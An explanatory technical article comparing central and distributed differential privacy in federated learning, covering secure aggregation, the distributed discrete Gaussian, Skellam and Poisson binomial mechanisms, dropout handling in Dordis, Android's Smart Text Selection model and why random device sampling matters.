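# Why distributed differential privacy trains less accurate models than central differential privacy

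## How private training works when the data stays on devices

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on what the output of a computation can reveal about any one person whose data went into it. In machine learning the output is a trained model, and developers meet the limit by adding random noise during training. The noise makes the model less accurate, by an amount that depends partly on who adds it. When people's data is on their phones, a company can ask them to trust its server to add the noise (central differential privacy), or it can have the phones add it, so that nobody has to trust the server with unprotected data (distributed differential privacy). Central training has produced more accurate models, even though both approaches can add the same amount of noise to the same sum of the phones' model updates.

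### One round of training

In federated learning, many devices jointly train one model. The raw data stays on the devices, and a server combines the results of their training. Each participating device, usually a phone, is called a client and holds one person's data. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) dates the idea to about 2016 and lists Google, Apple and Meta among the companies that run it in production. Google's mobile keyboard, Gboard, uses it to learn to predict the next word.

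Training proceeds in rounds. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a practical guide written mostly at Google, set out the procedure behind Google's production language models. One round runs as follows:

1. The server sends the current model to a cohort, the set of clients that contribute to this round. A phone can join only while it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network.
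2. Each client trains its copy of the model briefly on its own data, then subtracts the old model from the new one. The difference is the client's update, a vector with one number for every parameter of the model.
3. Each client clips its update. If the vector is longer than a fixed bound L, the client scales it down to length L. With L = 1, an update of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size and keeps its direction, while an update of length 0.5 stays as it is.
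4. The server adds up the clipped updates, and in this version it also adds the noise.
5. The server divides the noisy sum by the size of the cohort and uses the result to adjust the model.

Then the next round begins with the adjusted model. A model for phones typically needs somewhere between 500 and 10,000 rounds.

Model updates can reveal private data even when the raw data stays on the phone. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) points out that someone who inspects a person's latest update can sometimes recover individual words that the person typed. Summing the updates helps, but the sum can still reveal information about one person, especially if that person's update is unusually large. Clipping limits every update to length at most L, so adding or removing one client changes the sum by at most L, however unusual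 that client's data is. This maximum change is called the sensitivity of the sum, and it determines how much noise the sum needs.

### What the guarantee promises

Let D be the data of all clients, and let D′ be the same data after one person has joined or left, taking along everything on that person's device. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

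Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Suppose training without Alice's phone would produce a certain kind of model 1% of the time. Training with her phone would then produce it at most about 2.7% of the time if ε = 1, or 1.1% if ε = 0.1, plus δ in each case. Someone who sees the model therefore learns little about whether Alice took part, let alone what she typed. The second parameter, δ, is a small allowance for failure, which Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, suggests keeping at one in a million or less. Ponomareva and colleagues call values of ε below 1 strong and values below 10 reasonable. The formula describes the worst case, in which an attacker already knows everybody else's data, so ε = 10 can protect people better in practice than its factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, would imply.

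Much of the work on private machine learning protects single examples, such as one message. This is weak protection for somebody who has typed ten thousand messages, many of them about the same illness. Federated learning is well suited to protecting all of a person's data together, because the data is already grouped by device. However, a device is only a proxy for its owner. In the guide's example, a person with two accounts in a system that protects each account with ε = 1 has an effective ε of 2.

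The standard way to meet the definition is the Gaussian mechanism, which adds independent normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each coordinate of the sum. For ε below 1, it is enough to set σ = L·√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, where L is the clipping bound. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, σ is about 10.6L. The noise only has to hide one person's contribution, so σ doesn't depend on the number of clients, and a larger cohort makes the noise smaller relative to the sum.

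That covers a single release, but training makes thousands of them from overlapping groups of people. Steinke illustrates the danger with an employer who pays for health benefits and sees a running count of employees in treatment for cancer. Each count looks harmless alone, but if the count rises by one on the day a new employee starts, the employer has evidence that the new employee is in treatment. Differential privacy limits this risk through a property called composition, which means that several private releases are still private together, though with a weaker guarantee that can be calculated. Under the simplest rule, k releases that each satisfy differential privacy with parameter ε together satisfy it with parameter kε.

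That rule greatly overestimates the privacy loss for Gaussian noise. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (Bun and Steinke, 2016) defined zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which measures the loss with a single number, ρ. For one noisy sum, ρ equals L²/(2σ²), and the values from successive rounds add up. A total of ρ converts back to the usual ε and δ through ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), for any δ.

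If training runs for 1,000 rounds with σ = 100L and, in the worst case, one person takes part in every round, then ρ is 0.00005 per round and 0.05 for the whole run. At δ = 10⁻⁶, this total converts to an ε of about 1.7, whereas adding up the ε of each round would give about 53. Because ρ is inversely proportional to σ², a run four times as long needs only twice the noise for the same guarantee.

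Differential privacy also holds after later processing, so the server can compute anything from a noisy sum, including the final model, without weakening the privacy guarantee. Privacy therefore depends on who can see the updates before the noise is added.

### Who adds the noise, and who must be trusted

There are three standard answers.

| Model | Who adds the noise | What the server sees | Whom a client must trust |
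|---|---|---|---|
| Central | The server | The updates or their exact sum | The server's operator, to add the noise and misuse nothing |
| Local | Each client, enough to protect it alone | Each noisy update | Nobody else |
| Distributed | Each client, a small share of what the sum needs | The noisy sum only | The cryptography, enough of the other clients, and the server to follow the protocol |

Distributed privacy requires less trust in the server than central privacy does, but it still requires some. The usual assumption is an honest-but-curious server, whose operator follows the protocol but tries to learn what they can from the data it receives. This covers an attacker who can read and store everything on the server but cannot install new code there. A dishonest operator is harder to defend against, because they could add specially crafted messages from fake clients to the sum to isolate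 one real person's contribution. Daly and colleagues list scalable defences against this attack as an open problem.

Distributed privacy also needs some way for the server to learn a sum without learning the terms. This is the job of secure aggregation.

### Secure aggregation with three clients

The protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues uses masks that cancel. Suppose clients A, B and C hold the values 5, 2 and 8, and everyone calculates modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number that the server does not know: 37 for A and B, 81 for A and C, and 14 for B and C. In each pair, the client that comes first alphabetically adds the number and the other subtracts it.

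- A sends 5 + 37 + 81 = 123, which is 23 modulo 100.
- B sends 2 − 37 + 14 = −21, which is 79.
- C sends 8 − 81 − 14 = −87, which is 13.

The server adds 23, 79 and 13 to get 115 and keeps the last two digits, 15, which is the sum of the clients' values, 5 + 2 + 8. The masks cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. The server can't learn a client's value from that client's message alone. For example, any value A might hold could have produced 23 with some mask, and all masks are equally likely. In real training, each value is a vector with perhaps millions of entries, so the clients do not exchange whole masks. Instead, each pair uses public keys relayed by the server to agree on a short secret seed, which both clients expand into the same mask of pseudorandom numbers. The arithmetic works only on whole numbers, so clients have to round their updates first.

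Phones make this harder because they drop out. If C loses its connection after the pairs have agreed on their masks, the server holds 23 and 79, which add up to 2 modulo 100 instead of the correct 7, because nothing cancels the masks 81 and 14. To handle this, every client splits its secret key into shares at the start and gives one share to each of the other clients. If a client drops out, any group of remaining clients above a set threshold can rebuild its key, and the server can then recompute the leftover masks and remove them.

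This repair can expose C's value if C was only slow. The server has just learned C's masks, so if C's message, 13, arrives late, the server can add back 81 and 14 to get 108, which wraps around to 8, C's value. To prevent this, Bonawitz and colleagues have each client add a second mask generated from a private seed, which the client also splits into shares. For each client, the survivors help the server rebuild either the key, if the client dropped out, or the private seed, if it finished, but never both.

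Secure aggregation cannot hide what the sum itself reveals. *LightSecAgg* (2021), which describes a later protocol of the same family, states that the original protocol requires N − D > T, where N is the number of clients, D is the number that drop out and T is the number that collude with the server. Three clients, A, B and C, meet this condition if C drops out and B colludes. But the server then learns the sum of A's and B's values and can subtract B's to get A's. Noise is needed because the server can recover A's value in this way even when the protocol works as intended.

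### The same sum over 10,000 clients

Suppose that 10,000 clients release the sum of their updates, and that privacy requires noise of variance σ² in each coordinate.

With central privacy the server adds noise of variance σ² once, and that is all the noise there is.

With local privacy, each client has to protect its own message, so each adds noise of variance σ². The variances of independent noises add up, so the sum over 10,000 clients has a variance of 10,000σ² and a standard deviation of 100σ. In the earlier example, σ was 100 times the clipping bound L. After the server divides by 10,000, central noise has a standard deviation of L/100 in each coordinate, while local noise has a standard deviation of L, which is as large as the longest whole update that clipping allows. Adding clients reduces the local noise only slowly. Ponomareva and colleagues say that local privacy needs n² clients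 to match n clients under central privacy, so matching 10,000 phones would take 100 million. They consider it impractical at present to protect whole persons with local privacy on phones.

With distributed privacy, each client adds Gaussian noise of variance σ²/10,000. This is much too little to protect the client by itself; measured by ρ, a single message seen alone would leak 10,000 times as much as the guarantee allows for the sum. But secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the 10,000 messages, in which the noise has variance σ². Because a sum of independent Gaussian draws is also Gaussian, this noise has the same distribution as the noise the server would add under central privacy. Its standard deviation is 100 times smaller than with local noise, and no client has to send the server an unprotected update.

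The calculation assumes that every client adds its share of the noise and keeps it secret. A client that colludes with the server can reveal its share, which the server can then subtract. *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) calculates how much extra noise is needed to guard against this. If only H of N parties are honest, their shares alone must reach the target variance, so every party has to add more noise, and the total variance grows to N/H times the target. In an experiment with 16 parties training a classifier of handwritten digits, accuracy fell as H shrank. With H = 1, each party has to add enough noise to protect itself without the others, as in local differential privacy, and the model was unusable at every finite ε. Dropouts cause a similar problem because the noise from any phone that leaves is missing from the total.

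With a large cohort, distributed privacy needs only modestly more noise than central privacy. If 10,000 clients assume that only half of them are honest, they double the variance of the total noise, which raises its standard deviation by about 41%. Local privacy would multiply the standard deviation by 100. Based on the amount of noise alone, distributed privacy should come close to matching central privacy.

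### The gap that remains

In October 2024, Daly and colleagues at Google Research wrote that "a notable performance gap remains" between models trained with central and with distributed privacy. They found that distributed privacy offers "acceptable utility for some tasks", while central privacy offers better utility but requires a trusted aggregator. They say the gap remains because the best private training methods rely on one of two techniques, both hard to carry out without a trusted server. The first, random device sampling, means choosing each round's devices at random and keeping the choice secret, so that the same noise gives each person more protection. The second, statefulness, means keeping information from one round for use in later ones. For example, a server can use its record of earlier noise to draw new noise that partly cancels it.

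This is at least the right kind of explanation. The 10,000-client calculation covers a single sum, where it is hard to see what could cause a large gap. Both techniques act across rounds. One depends on who takes part in each round, and the other on how the noise in one round relates to the noise in the next. A gap could therefore build up over a long training run even if every individual sum were as good as its central counterpart. But Daly and colleagues offer the explanation in a single paragraph of a paper about the future of the field. They don't quantify the gap, and they report no experiment that removes one of the two obstacles to see how much the gap shrinks.

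The guide by Ponomareva and colleagues, first posted in December 2025, describes much the same position a year later. In the version published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in July 2026, they write that distributing the noise brings "significant practical hurdles", that standard secure aggregation works poorly with noise that depends on earlier rounds, and that developers in practice report a central guarantee. They add that phones cannot be sampled at will because they are available only when idle and charging. Three of the guide's authors (Kairouz, McMahan and Xu) also co-wrote the 2024 paper, so the agreement between the two is weak confirmation.

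The guide also lists more hurdles than the two obstacles from 2024, sampling and statefulness. Multi-step cryptographic protocols require extra communication and computation from phones, and devices that drop out can undo the privacy guarantee unnoticed. These problems come with secure aggregation itself, whatever the sampling method or type of noise. If they also reduce accuracy, sampling and statefulness cannot fully explain the accuracy gap.

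## The distributed discrete Gaussian mechanism and the cost of secure aggregation itself

To test whether secure aggregation lowers accuracy, researchers can move the noise from the server to the clients and change nothing else. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Kairouz, Liu and Steinke, 2021) comes close to this experiment. It presents a complete protocol for distributed privacy and compares it with a trusted server that adds ordinary Gaussian noise. Both methods trained the same models on the same data, chose clients in the same way and drew fresh, independent noise in every round.

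### Why the sum needs noise

In the earlier three-client example, exposing A's value required a colluding client. But an exact sum violates differential privacy even when nobody colludes, because it is a fixed function of the data. If Alice's phone is in the cohort, the server obtains a particular sum with probability 1. Without her phone, it obtains that sum with probability 0, unless her update is zero. Differential privacy would then require 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which fails for every δ below 1.

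*Federated Experiment Design under Distributed Differential Privacy* (2023) states that secure aggregation alone provides no provable privacy guarantee. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) uses a less strict measure, mutual information, and treats the other clients' updates as the noise that hides any one client's update. How well they hide it depends on data that nobody controls. If only one client in the cohort changes a certain parameter, the sum for that parameter is that client's value. The paper acknowledges that aggregation without added noise can clearly fail to provide differential privacy.

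### Why the noise has to consist of whole numbers

Secure aggregation masks hide a value because they are drawn uniformly at random from the whole numbers 0 to m − 1. The real numbers have no uniform distribution, so no such mask exists for them. The masks also have to cancel exactly, and the rounding that computers apply to decimal fractions can prevent this.

Kairouz and colleagues have clients round their values first and then add whole-number noise. If clients instead added ordinary Gaussian noise and then rounded, the standard guarantee would apply to the sum of the unrounded values. The server sees the sum of the rounded values, which can't be calculated from the unrounded sum, so the guarantee would not automatically carry over. The whole-number noise comes from the discrete Gaussian distribution, a bell curve restricted to the whole numbers, which gives each whole number x a probability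 proportional to exp(−x²/(2s²)). For the same s, it gives the same value of ρ as the continuous version.

### What the clients and the server do

The protocol has three main settings: the clipping bound L, the grid spacing g, which determines how finely clients round, and the modulus m. As an example, take a model with only four parameters, an update of (5, 0, 0, 0), and the settings L = 1, g = 0.08 and m = 64. The client proceeds as follows:

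1. It clips the update to length L, which gives (1, 0, 0, 0).
2. It rotates the vector to flatten it. The client flips the signs of randomly chosen coordinates and multiplies the result by a Walsh–Hadamard matrix, whose entries all equal +1/√d or −1/√d for a vector with d coordinates. The length stays the same, but the single large value spreads out: (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5).
3. It divides by g to measure the vector in grid steps: (6.25, 6.25, 6.25, 6.25).
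4. It rounds each coordinate at random, here to 6 with probability 75% and to 7 with probability 25%, so that the result is correct on average. Suppose it gets (6, 7, 6, 6).
5. It adds discrete Gaussian noise with 1/n of the variance that the sum needs, where n is the size of the cohort. If it draws (−8, 1, 0, 2), the vector becomes (−2, 8, 6, 8).
6. It reduces every coordinate modulo 64, which turns −2 into 62, and passes (62, 8, 6, 8) to secure aggregation.

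The server receives only the sum of these vectors, modulo m. It reads numbers above m/2 as negative, so 62 would again mean −2. Then it reverses the rotation, using the same public random signs as the clients, and multiplies the result by g. These steps do not weaken the privacy guarantee, because they start from a sum that is already private.

The rotation keeps the numbers small enough for the modulus. Suppose 100 clients each send an update of length L, all of it in the same one of 2²⁰ parameters. Without the rotation, the sum would reach 100L in that coordinate, and every coordinate would need a range that large. With the rotation, no coordinate of the sum exceeds 100L/1,024, or about 0.1L, before noise is added.

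Rounding in step 4 can lengthen the vector. If all four coordinates round up, the vector becomes (7, 7, 7, 7), and its length grows from 12.5 to 14. The noise must hide the longest vector that any client could send, so this extra length requires more noise. Each client therefore repeats the rounding until the length falls below a set limit. This reduces the noise needed but makes the result very slightly wrong on average.

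### Adding up discrete Gaussians

Discrete Gaussian draws, unlike ordinary Gaussian ones, do not add up to exactly the same kind of noise. If two clients draw x and z − x, which add up to z, the probability of this pair is proportional to

exp(−z²/(4s²)) · exp(−(x − z/2)²/s²).

The first factor is the bell curve wanted for the sum. The probability of z is proportional to this factor times the total of the second factor over all whole numbers x. That total would be the same for every z if the noise were continuous, but with whole-number noise it depends slightly on whether z is even or odd. This is because the second factor is centred at z/2, which is a whole number when z is even and halfway between two whole numbers when z is odd.

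The difference matters only when the noise is very small. With s² = 0.25, even sums are about 40% too likely relative to odd ones. With s² = 3, Kairouz and colleagues prove that the probabilities deviate from those of a discrete Gaussian by at most about one part in a trillion.

For n clients and d parameters, one form of their privacy bound for a single round is

ρ = Δ²/(2σ²) + τd, with τ = 10 · Σ exp(−2π²s²k/(k+1)), summed over k from 1 to n − 1.

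Here σ² is the variance of the total noise and Δ is the maximum length of an update after rounding. The first term is the value for central Gaussian noise, with Δ in place of L. The second is the added privacy loss because the sum of the clients' noise is not exactly a discrete Gaussian. For 100 clients, 2²⁰ parameters and s = 2, the second term is less than 10⁻¹⁰. At s = 1, even the tighter of the paper's two bounds adds more than 0.1 to ρ in every round, which is far too much over a thousand rounds. Each client's share of the noise therefore has to span at least about two grid steps. A larger cohort makes each share smaller, so it may need a finer grid.

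### How close the accuracy came

Kairouz and colleagues first tested single sums, with randomly generated vectors in place of model updates. With 16 bits per value, the error was nearly the same as with central Gaussian noise. They then trained models for three tasks on public data that keeps each person's contributions together:

| Task | People in the data | Clients per round | Rounds | Model parameters |
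|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten characters (Federated EMNIST) | 3,400 | 100 | 1,500 | 1.0 million |
| Predicting the tags of posts on the programming site Stack Overflow | 342,477 | 60 | 1,500 | 5.0 million |
| Predicting the next word in Stack Overflow posts | 342,477 | 100 | 1,600 | 4.1 million |

They report that distributed noise matched central noise at the same ε whenever the clients used enough bits. For next-word prediction, their poster on the mechanism gives the threshold as 14 bits per value and shows curves for ε = 2.5, 5 and 10. The only remaining difference they mention is a slight gap on handwritten characters in an extreme setting with ε = 3, which they attribute mainly to their privacy calculation. They used a precise formula for central noise but had only a looser, general one for their own mechanism, and a looser formula can require more noise for the same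 ε.

They also ran next-word prediction with 1,000 clients per round and 18 bits, close to the scale of real deployments, and again found no loss of accuracy compared with central noise. This result is weaker evidence about strong privacy, because only the run whose noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 times the clipping bound had an ε of around 10. At 0.3 times the bound, ε was about 234. The run with the least noise, at 0.07 times the bound, reached an accuracy of about 25.2%.

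### What the bits pay for

With a fixed number of bits, a finer grid covers a narrower range. If a coordinate of the noisy sum falls outside the range, it wraps around, and a large positive number becomes a large negative one. Kairouz and colleagues usually chose the range to cover three or four standard deviations on each side of zero, and according to the poster, the probability of wrapping was often below 0.05%. With two standard deviations, wrap-around visibly reduced accuracy.

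The formulas for the distributed discrete Gaussian mechanism show why 16 bits suffice and 12 may not. Suppose the total noise has standard deviation L, the model has d = 2²⁰ parameters, and the range covers ±3L. With 16 bits, this range contains 65,536 grid points, so the spacing g between them is about L/10,900. Rounding then adds at most about g²d/4 to the squared length of an update, which raises the noise variance needed by about 0.2%.

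With 12 bits, the grid is 16 times coarser and the effect is 256 times larger, or about 56%. The extra noise needs a wider range, which makes the grid coarser still and requires more noise, until the variance settles at about 2.3 times its original value. With 11 bits, it never settles. The tag prediction runs fit this pattern. With 12 bits, they converged only at ε = 15, where the model needed comparatively little noise.

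Sixteen bits per value is modest, since ordinary training commonly uses 32 bits per parameter. The protocol wastes some space because the rotation requires the number of coordinates to be a power of two. For the tag prediction model, which has 5,000,500 parameters, clients have to pad each update to 8,388,608 values. According to the paper's accuracy theorem, doubling the number of clients adds at most roughly one and a half bits per value. The theorem also shows that, with enough bits, the squared error is of the same order as that of central noise.

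### Two later mechanisms

Agarwal, Kairouz and Liu (2021), in *The Skellam Mechanism for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, replaced the discrete Gaussian with the Skellam distribution, the difference between two independent Poisson variables. Because the sum of independent Poisson variables is also Poisson, the sum of independent Skellam noises is exactly Skellam, and the penalty τd disappears. Skellam noise is also easy to sample with standard software. Its privacy guarantee is slightly worse than that of Gaussian noise with the same variance, but the gap vanishes as the variance grows.

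The practical gain in accuracy is less clear. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the discrete Gaussian performs worse than Skellam noise when very many clients each add very little noise, and their calculations for single queries support this. But in their training experiments on handwritten characters, Shakespeare's plays and Stack Overflow, the two performed alike, and both matched central Gaussian noise given enough bits. They call the difference negligible once the grid is fine enough. The advantage of Skellam noise is therefore mostly convenience, unless bits are scarce or cohorts are huge.

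*The Poisson binomial mechanism for secure and private federated learning* (Chen, Özgür and Kairouz, 2022) describes a mechanism that adds no separate noise. Each client uses its value to set the bias of a simulated coin, then sends the number of heads from a fixed number of tosses, which follows a binomial distribution. This number has a known maximum, so the clients can choose a modulus large enough that the sum of the counts never wraps around. The server's estimate of the sum of the clients' values is correct on average. Chen and colleagues prove that the mechanism has the same trade-off between privacy and accuracy as continuous Gaussian noise.

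Papers on three different mechanisms reach the same conclusion about accuracy, but they are not independent evidence because Kairouz is an author of all three.

### Clients that collude and clients that leave

The privacy bound of Kairouz and colleagues counts only trustworthy clients, so clients must also add the extra noise for collusion described earlier. If a fraction γ of the cohort may collude, the total noise variance rises by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 10%, the variance rises by 11% and the standard deviation by 5%, while for γ = 1% the standard deviation rises by only 0.5%.

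*Dordis* (Jiang, Wang and Chen, 2024), which describes a system for distributed privacy on unreliable devices, considers about 1% realistic and points out that 1% of Apple's more than two billion active devices would be about 20 million. This argument assumes that the server picks its cohorts as agreed, but a dishonest operator could fill a cohort with the few devices they control.

Phones that drop out are a bigger problem than phones that collude. If 40% of the cohort drops out after each phone's share of the noise is fixed, the sum contains only 60% of the planned noise variance, and the privacy loss ρ of that round rises by two thirds. When Jiang and colleagues trained three models with a planned ε of 6, a 40% dropout rate raised the actual ε to between 8.2 and 8.7.

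Kairouz and colleagues note that the server can add the missing noise itself. This protects people from anyone who later sees the model, but not from the server, which has already seen the sum with too little noise.

The obvious precautions can greatly reduce accuracy. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 100 simulated clients with availability patterns from real phones trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Without any correction, the model reached 60.7% accuracy, but ε rose to 8.6. Stopping as soon as ε reached 6 cut accuracy to 41.0%. Planning for 80% dropout resulted in an ε of 2.3 and 56.3% accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the same precaution reduced accuracy from 32.7% to 5.9%.

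Dordis instead has clients add extra noise, and the server then removes the excess. Suppose four clients take part, up to two may drop out, and the sum needs noise of variance 1. Each client adds noise of variance 1/2, made up of three independent parts with variances 1/4, 1/12 and 1/6.

- If nobody leaves, the server removes the second and third parts, and the four clients' remaining noise has a variance of 4 × 1/4 = 1.
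- If one client leaves, the server removes only the third part, which leaves 3 × (1/4 + 1/12) = 1.
- If two clients leave, the server removes nothing, and the remaining noise has a variance of 2 × 1/2 = 1.

Each client generates each part of its noise from a separate short random seed. To let the server subtract a part, the client reveals only that part's seed. Clients also split their seeds into shares for one another, in case a client drops out during the removal. A dishonest server could claim that no clients had dropped out and so remove too much noise. To prevent this, each client that sends an update also signs the round number, and the others check the signatures before they reveal any seeds.

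The scheme kept ε at 6 at every dropout rate up to 40%, and its accuracy was at most 0.9 percentage points lower than that of training without the correction. At 40% dropout, the CIFAR-10 model was slightly more accurate with the correction (64.2%) than without it (63.8%). The tests were small, with 16 clients per round on CIFAR-10. δ was also set to one divided by the number of clients, which is 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and gives a much weaker guarantee than the one in a million that Steinke suggests.

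Secure aggregation also slows training. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, it took up to 97% of the time in each round. Removing excess noise lengthened rounds by up to 34%, although better scheduling made them up to 2.4 times as fast. Comparisons over a fixed number of rounds leave out this extra time. A developer with a deadline might have to use fewer rounds or smaller cohorts, and a smaller cohort makes the noise larger relative to the sum.

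### What the comparison holds equal

The values of ε that Kairouz and colleagues report for model training assume that each round's clients are a random sample and that their identities stay secret. Kairouz and colleagues state that this assumption holds only for people such as the analysts who receive the model, and not for the party that contacts the clients, which is normally the server.

In the run with 1,000 clients and noise of 0.5 times the clipping bound, the reported ε for the whole training is about 10. But against a server that knows who took part, a client's ρ is 2 after a single round. By the earlier formula, that is an ε of about 12.5 at δ = 10⁻⁶, and it grows with every further round.

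The assumption is reasonable for central privacy, where a trusted server can keep its sample secret, but in distributed privacy the clients want protection from the server itself. The experiments therefore give distributed privacy an advantage that it would not have in practice, and the developers of Android's text selection model later had to train without it. The experiments also use independent noise throughout, so central privacy loses the advantage of correlated noise, which its best methods use.

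With both of these held equal, there was almost no difference in accuracy between distributed and central training at 14 to 16 bits per value. Rounding and a small share of colluding clients add at most a few per cent to the noise, and Dordis can correct for dropouts with little loss of accuracy. Secure aggregation makes rounds slower and more complicated, but for a given number of rounds and clients it can account for only a small part of the accuracy gap.

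## Android's text selection model, trained without random device sampling

Android's Smart Text Selection predicts how much text a user wants to select when they tap a word, and extends the selection, for example to a whole address. In March 2023, Google announced that it was training the feature's model with distributed differential privacy. *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (Hartmann and Kairouz, 2023) reports that no earlier federated learning system had given a formal guarantee against an honest-but-curious server. The guarantee for Google's model was very weak, and Daly and colleagues later connected its weakness to the lack of random device sampling.

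### The model and its guarantee

Google first trained the model on web pages in which addresses and phone numbers were already marked, but such text is tidier than what people see on their phones. *Predicting Text Selections with Federated Learning* (Hartmann, 2021) describes the switch to training on the phones themselves, where each user correction to a suggested selection provides the right answer for training. The switch typically raised accuracy on selections of several words by 5% to 7%, and on addresses by 8% to 20%, depending on the language.

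The 2021 version of the model used secure aggregation but gave no formal privacy guarantee. For the 2023 version, Hartmann and Kairouz had the phones add noise with the discrete Gaussian and Skellam mechanisms. They report that this method, using 12 bits per parameter, matched the accuracy of central differential privacy in tests on public data and in production.

Twelve bits had been too few for Kairouz and colleagues' tag prediction model unless the noise was small, as it was on Android. Hartmann and Kairouz chose an amount of noise that would maintain the text selection model's quality, and they describe the resulting ε as "in the hundreds". At ε = 100, the definition allows one person's participation to multiply the probability of an outcome by e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits, so the guarantee rules out practically nothing. If ε was 200 at δ = 10⁻⁶, then by the formula for ρ, lowering ε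 to 10 would take about nine times as much noise.

Daly and colleagues write that the noise was too small to give a meaningful formal privacy guarantee in a system that cannot sample devices at random. Google relied instead on a test for evidence that the noise protected users.

### Testing for memorised secrets

The test comes from *The Secret Sharer* by Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018). They plant an invented secret, called a canary, in the training data and measure how strongly the trained model has memorized it. One canary was the sentence "The random number is 281265017". After training, they ranked all one billion nine-digit versions of the sentence by the probability the model assigned to each. If the model had learned nothing about the planted number, that number would be equally likely to land at any rank from one to a billion, but it ranked first.

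They convert the rank into a score called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank).

With a billion candidates, exposure runs from 0 to about 30, and a canary that the model has not memorised has a median exposure of 1. Carlini and colleagues could extract canaries from a model only when their exposure was at or near the maximum. They also recovered real credit card and social security numbers from models trained on the emails of employees at Enron, an energy company.

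Hartmann and Kairouz compared training runs that used secure aggregation alone with runs that also had different amounts of noise. Even a little noise more than doubled the rank of the relevant canaries. Google based its statement that memorisation fell by more than half on this result.

Doubling a canary's rank lowers its exposure by 1 and means that an attacker who tries the candidates in order needs twice as many guesses. How much this helps depends on the original rank, but Hartmann and Kairouz published only the ratio of the ranks. If a canary moves from first place to second, the attacker still finds it on the second guess. A canary in place 100 million was already hard to guess before it moved to place 200 million.

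Even a very good score would not amount to a guarantee, as an experiment by Carlini and colleagues shows. They trained a small language model with different amounts of noise and one canary:

| Training | ε | Exposure of the canary |
|---|---|---|
| Without noise | none | 31.0 |
| Very little noise | 1,000,000,000 | 2.8 |
| Moderate noise | 5.26 | 1.8 |
| Strong noise | 0.65 | 1.1 |

Between the second row and the last, ε falls by a factor of more than a billion, while exposure falls by less than 2. Either ε greatly overstates the real risk when it is large, or the test misses leaks that a better attack would find. The test is too narrow to show which, because it covers only one kind of secret and one kind of attack.

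The canary test also assumes an attacker who can only query a model. The phones added noise to protect people from the server, which has much more information than that attacker because it sees the noisy sum of every round. Doubling a canary's rank in the finished model is therefore little evidence of what the server could learn from those sums.

### How random sampling strengthens a guarantee

Suppose each round includes Alice with a probability of 1%, and nobody learns which rounds included her. An attacker who thinks they see a trace of her data in a round has to consider that she was probably absent from it. This added privacy is called privacy amplification by sampling.

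Suppose a round satisfies ε-differential privacy, taking δ = 0 for simplicity, and includes Alice with probability q, independently of everyone else. Fix the other participants and any set S of possible outputs. Let a be the probability that the output lies in S when Alice is not in the round, and b the probability when she is. Then b ≤ e^ε · a, by the definition of differential privacy.

If Alice never joined the system, the output lies in S with probability a. If she did join, the probability is a mixture:

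(1 − q)a + qb ≤ (1 − q)a + q·e^ε·a = (1 + q(e^ε − 1))·a.

Her joining therefore multiplies the probability by at most 1 + q(e^ε − 1). It also cannot reduce the probability by more than this factor, because b ≥ e^(−ε) · a. The bound holds for every choice of the other participants, so it holds on average too. The sampled round thus satisfies differential privacy with the smaller parameter

ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)).

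If δ is not zero, it shrinks to qδ.

Sampling reduces ε by a much larger factor when ε is already small. At q = 1%, ε = 1 becomes about 0.017, which is almost 60 times smaller, but ε = 8 only becomes about 3.4. The formula roughly multiplies a small ε by q, but for a large ε it roughly subtracts ln(1/q), which is 4.6 at q = 1%. Sampling can't replace the noise that is missing at ε = 8, because an attacker can often recognise Alice's contribution when it is there, and the chance that she was absent does little to hide it.

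### What sampling saves over a whole training run

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) is the training method that benefits most from random sampling. In each round, it includes each person with probability q, clips the included people's updates, adds fresh Gaussian noise to their sum and adjusts the model. Sampling strengthens the privacy guarantee of each round, so the losses that composition adds up are much smaller.

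Apple's paper *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (Talwar, Jina and colleagues, 2024) calculates the effect for typical settings: noise with a standard deviation of 5.1 times the clipping bound, a q of 2%, 2,500 rounds of training and a δ of 10⁻⁸.

| What the privacy calculation assumes | ε for the whole run |
|---|---|
| Nobody learns who took part in which round | 0.8 |
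| The attacker knows, and each person took part in about 50 rounds | 8.3 |
| The attacker knows, and a person may have taken part in every round | over 100 |

The first two rows can describe the same training run, with the same cohorts, noise and accuracy, and differ only in what the attacker knows. Without random sampling, reaching ε = 0.8 against an attacker who knows the 50 rounds would require raising the noise from 5.1 to about 45 times the clipping bound. That is almost nine times as much noise, and it would make the model less accurate.

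Talwar and colleagues give a rule of thumb that keeping the sample secret multiplies ε by about √q, where q is the fraction of devices used in each round. They estimate that a round typically uses one device in several hundred, which would make ε at least ten times smaller.

### Why phones cannot be sampled at random

The proof requires that Alice be included at random, with a known probability and independently of who else takes part. It also requires that no one the guarantee is meant to protect her from learns whether she was included.

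Phones don't meet the condition of random sampling because they join training only while they are idle, charging and on an unmetered network. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018), on an early Google keyboard model, notes that this mostly means phones charging overnight. Availability therefore follows a daily cycle, which varies with geography and demographics, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019). *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's training system, points out that in some countries most people rarely have access to an unmetered network, so their phones can seldom join.

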